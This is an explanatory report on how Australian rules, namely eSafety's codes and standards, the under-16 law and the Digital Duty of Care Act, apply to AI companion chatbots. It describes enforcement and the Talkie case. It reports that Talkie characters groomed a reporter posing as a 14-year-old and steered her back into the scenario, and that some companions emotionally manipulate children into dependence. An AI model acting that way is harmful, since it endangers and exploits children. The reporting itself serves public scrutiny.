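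According to eSafety's guidance for companies, *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025), industry associations draft the codes, and eSafety registers a code if it is satisfied that it gives the community appropriate safeguards. eSafety writes the standards itself, for instance when it has rejected an industry draft. AI companions generally come under a 2024 standard for unlawful material and an industry code for age-restricted material. The standard covers sexual chat that depicts a child, whoever the user is, while the code aims to keep sexual chat about adults away from users under 18.

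The difference affects how quickly a company can face a fine. eSafety can go straight to court over a breach of a standard. If a company breaches a code, eSafety can direct it to comply, and the company risks a penalty only if it ignores that direction. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million in both cases.

The standard already applied during the months the notices covered. On 2 September 2025, eSafety recorded that an unnamed service had breached section 22, which deals with disrupting and deterring child sexual exploitation material. The four companies' answers about CSEA could therefore also be evidence of whether they were complying with a rule that carried penalties. The code on pornography and self-harm had not yet started, so their answers on those subjects could not be evidence of compliance with it. eSafety registered the Age-Restricted Material Codes in 2025. Three of them, for search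 engines, internet providers and hosting services, took effect first, and the other six followed on 9 March 2026.

### What a companion with sexual chat has to do

eSafety's guidance treats a service that lets users generate material with machine learning models as a "designated internet service", a broad category that also includes most websites and apps. Written material counts, so a companion app that can write sexual chat can fall under the rules even if it doesn't produce pictures.

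The company first has to establish its level of risk. In *Notice directing compliance with Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code*, a May 2026 direction to an unnamed service, eSafety treated the service as a "high impact" generative AI service with a tier 1 risk profile, the highest, under clause 4.4(b) of the code. A companion that writes sexual chat would probably get the same rating.

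The company can then stop the companion from producing restricted material for anyone, in which case it does not need to check ages. Or it can keep the sexual chat and check that users are 18 or older. Clause 10.1 requires this check either before users enter the service or before they can generate the restricted material. Clause 10.19 requires a check before users can access online pornography, which presumably matters most if the app also displays ready-made sexual images.

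Asking users for their age is unlikely to be enough. eSafety's March 2026 media release *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* says that age checks must be accurate, robust, fair and reliable, and that pornography sites can no longer rely on a button labelled "I am 18 years or older". Letting users state their own age at signup, as Nomi did, is much the same kind of check.

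Inman Grant said the codes would direct at-risk children to "real, lifesaving support", but in the release eSafety describes a specific duty to do this only for search engines, which must put a mental health referral first when someone searches for suicide or disordered eating. eSafety does not say in the release whether companion chatbots have a similar duty when a user writes about suicide.

### Compliance and enforcement

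A week before the March deadline, 30 of 50 AI products had taken no apparent steps to comply, according to Reuters' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines*. Reuters reached that figure by giving the most popular text-based products prompts that asked for restricted content, reading their published policies, and taking account of what the companies told it.

Companion chatbots did worse than the group as a whole. Three-quarters had no working or planned filters or age checks. One-sixth had no published email address for reporting breaches, which the code also requires. Nomi, Candy AI, Pi and Kindroid told Reuters they planned to comply but did not say how. HammerAI said it would block Australians at first. The review cannot show how many companies complied once the code was in force, and some may have been preparing without saying so.

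Many of these companies are small and foreign, and may not worry much about an Australian fine. eSafety told Reuters that it could also take action over "gatekeeper services such as search engines and app stores". The companies would find it harder to do without Apple and Google than to ignore a regulator. App stores have their own code, which requires them to rate apps appropriately and to stop under-18s downloading those rated R18+, but it doesn't stop a child from opening a companion's website in a browser.

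eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes*, its public log of action over the codes and standards, names no AI companion provider. The latest entry is from 6 November 2026. Since the codes took effect in March, the log has gained five entries. Two name the service: Telegram, which eSafety took to court over pro-terror material, and Roblox, which promised changes to protect children. eSafety withheld the other three names "on public safety grounds".

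Two of those three cases, from 19 May and 16 June, could involve companion chatbots. Both services breached clauses 10.1 and 10.19 by letting users generate and view pornography without proper age checks. A website that makes pornographic images would also fit that description, and the published direction for the May case doesn't show which kind of service it was. eSafety may have withheld the names to avoid advertising the services. The service in the November case fell under the code for messaging, gaming and similar services, and had not assessed its risks.

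The log covers only formal action, so it would not include a company that changed or left after a few emails. Chub AI's withdrawal in October 2025 does not appear in it.

### Why the under-16 law probably does not cover most companions

Since 10 December 2025, the Social Media Minimum Age law has required certain platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. In their briefing for Parliament, *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024*, Fraser and Griffiths note that the bill left eSafety to write guidelines on those steps.

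The under-16 law applies to a service only if it meets a test in section 63C of the Online Safety Act. The service's sole purpose, or a significant one, must be social interaction between two or more users. It must also let users link to or interact with each other, and post material. The Minister can add conditions, which would only narrow the law, or name a service directly in a rule.

A standalone companion app fails the first condition because its user talks only to software. The law therefore does not cover it unless the Minister names it, which does not appear to have happened. Coverage is less certain for an app where people also publish characters, comment on them or message each other. Such an app would probably meet the other two conditions, so the dispute would be over whether social interaction was a significant purpose of the app.

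The under-16 law restricts who can have an account on a covered platform, however harmless its content is, while the codes restrict the material that people under 18 can access. A 17-year-old can therefore have an Instagram account but should not be able to have a sexual conversation with a companion. A 10-year-old cannot have an Instagram account but can lawfully use a companion that filters out all restricted material.

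### Talkie

Both sets of rules could apply to Talkie, a companion app from a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company MiniMax. According to eSafety's guide page *Talkie*, users can create and share AI characters and also chat with other people. The under-16 law is therefore more likely to cover it than Nomi, for example. But eSafety says entries in its guide to popular apps are not assessments against any legal definition, and it has not published a view on whether the law covers Talkie.

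Even Talkie's minimum age is unclear. The guide lists it as 16. The Herald Sun's *Inside the ‘AI playground’ where chatbots encourage children to act out abuse*, written before the March codes took effect, found a restricted "teenager mode" for users from 14, which children could avoid by claiming to be 18. The reporter opened an account in this mode as a 14-year-old girl. Within ten minutes, a character playing a teacher had begun to groom her, and the app's suggested replies kept steering her back to the scenario when she tried to leave. The newspaper also noted that Talkie had not received one of the October 2025 notices.

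A joint investigation by the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) and the UK's Bureau of Investigative Journalism had more effect. It collected accounts from parents in Australia and the United States who had found sexual and abusive conversations between their children and Talkie's characters. IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026) reported that Apple removed the app worldwide, citing sexual content, after the reporters asked it for comment. Both Apple and Google had listed Talkie as for adults only.

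Apple removed Talkie from the App Store on 17 or 18 November, but copies already on people's iPhones still worked, according to *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (Faisal, 2026). Talkie also remained on the web and on Google Play, where people had downloaded it more than 50 million times. Talkie then blocked web users in Australia and the UK, according to a one-sentence Cedar News report, *AI companion app blocked in Australia after ABC investigation* (2026).

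There is no public sign that eSafety was involved in either step. Apple's removal was worldwide and followed questions from journalists, so Australian rules were probably not the main reason. The rules may have had more influence on the web block, which covered only two countries. However, the two news organisations are based in those same countries, so Talkie may have been responding to bad publicity instead.

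If, after 9 March, Talkie was still offering sexual chat to anyone who claimed to be 18, it was probably breaching the code for up to eight months. eSafety may have been investigating without saying so. But as far as the public record shows, two news organisations and an app store took the action that eSafety had said in March it might get app stores to take.

### What the Digital Duty of Care Act adds

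eSafety may have concerns about a companion even if it complies fully with the codes. The regulator told Reuters it had heard of children as young as 10 talking to chatbots for up to six hours a day, and was concerned about companies using "emotional manipulation" to keep them there. The age-restricted codes barely cover those conversations if they contain no sexual, violent or self-harm material.

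The Digital Duty of Care Act, which Parliament passed on 25 November 2026, goes further. On 28 October, the lower house accepted an amendment from the independent MP Kate Chaney that added a type of chatbot behaviour to the bill's harms. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which took the wording from the Guardian, reports that the amendment covers chatbot output or behaviour that "simulates emotional intimacy and encourages or fosters a child's dependence on it" as a substitute for relationships with people. The Senate later changed other parts of the bill, but news reports of those changes do not mention this amendment, so the wording probably survived.

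Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* points out that the amendment does not ban children from using chatbots. It bans affectionate chatbots only if the intimacy comes with dependence that replaces human relationships. This may be hard to prove. A lonely child might use a companion heavily because they have few friends, or have few friends partly because they use it heavily, and it may be impossible to tell which from the chat logs alone. eSafety would have an easier case against a companion that begged a child not to log off or told them that their friends did not understand them.

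The general duty is broader. The Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), published in September, required services to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". It required companies to weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of preventing it and the effect on privacy. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reported that the bill that passed instead required "appropriate action", and that companies must assess their risks every year.

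The draft also repealed the industry codes and standards and deleted the definition of the Expectations. If the final Act did the same, it will remove the basis for notices like those of October 2025, and companies will have to publish or submit transparency reports under new provisions. Information Age confirms at least that the new law supersedes the codes. Under the draft, both the duty and the repeal start 12 months after Royal Assent, so in late November 2027 at the earliest, and the codes still apply until then.

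The Act also adds ways to find out what a service does. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's report on the bill, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), lists new compliance and investigative powers, schemes to give researchers access to data, and "sock puppet identities". These are presumably invented accounts used to see how a service treats a particular kind of user, as when the Herald Sun's reporter posed as a 14-year-old. The committee discusses them under research, so they may be mainly for researchers.

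A late deal with the Greens, whose votes the government needed in the Senate, raised the maximum penalty from the proposed A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue. Five per cent exceeds A$109 million only if annual revenue is above A$2.18 billion, and almost certainly none of the four companies that received notices earns that much. If the percentage had replaced the fixed sum, a company with revenue below A$990 million would face a lower maximum than under the codes. But Information Age gives the penalty as A$109 million "or up to 5 per cent", which suggests that the fixed sum remains for smaller companies.

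The Greens also won a right for people to sue companies directly. Tina Popa, a law lecturer quoted in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026), describes this as a right to sue social media companies, while Information Age says it covers AI services too. This could matter more than a fine to the parents of a child harmed by a companion chatbot, because the government keeps the fine.

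### Would the Act lead to censorship?

The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador, David Brat, argued that vaguely defined harms and large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech, and that compliance costs would fall disproportionately on American companies. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reported both objections (ABC News here is the American network, not the Australian broadcaster that investigated Talkie).

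The complaint about vagueness has some basis. Senator Sarah Henderson, the opposition's communications spokesperson, objected to "undefined concepts of harm", and the "Harm" section of the September draft said what could cause harm without defining it. The draft listed many specific kinds of harmful material, including pornography and encouragement of suicide, but it also covered anything that "could inflict serious harm to a child" and let the Minister add to the lists. The opposition complained in a Liberal Party statement, *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, that provisions like these gave the Minister too much power.

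Most of this debate was about social media, where a cautious platform might delete what people say to each other. With a companion chatbot, the closest equivalent is adults losing access to lawful sexual or violent fiction because the company cannot tell them from children. There is already some evidence of this under the codes. Of the 20 products in the Reuters review that had done something to comply, 11 filtered restricted content for everyone or blocked Australia altogether. A company facing a larger penalty and a less specific duty may be even more inclined to do so.

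The Communications Minister, Anika Wells, replied that the law was "not about disagreeing with feminism or about expressing an opinion" and that it aimed to protect children from content promoting hatred and violence. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said the law put the onus on technology companies to make the online environment safer. The government also argued for replacing the existing rules. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) notes that an independent review had found those rules had not kept pace with changes online. These arguments don't really address the worry that companies will remove too much to be safe.

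Inman Grant had welcomed the planned duty in March, saying it would "further strengthen protections in the future". She said this six months before the government published the draft, so she was not responding to the later objections.

On costs, Wells said that the law would not cover low-risk small businesses, such as a café with a website. This is little help to a small companion company, because its service is not low-risk. The September draft also let the Minister exempt services that Australians use "minimally", even if they are dangerous. Nomi might qualify on usage alone, since 0.3% of children in eSafety's survey had used it, but it is hard to see why a Minister would want to exempt it.
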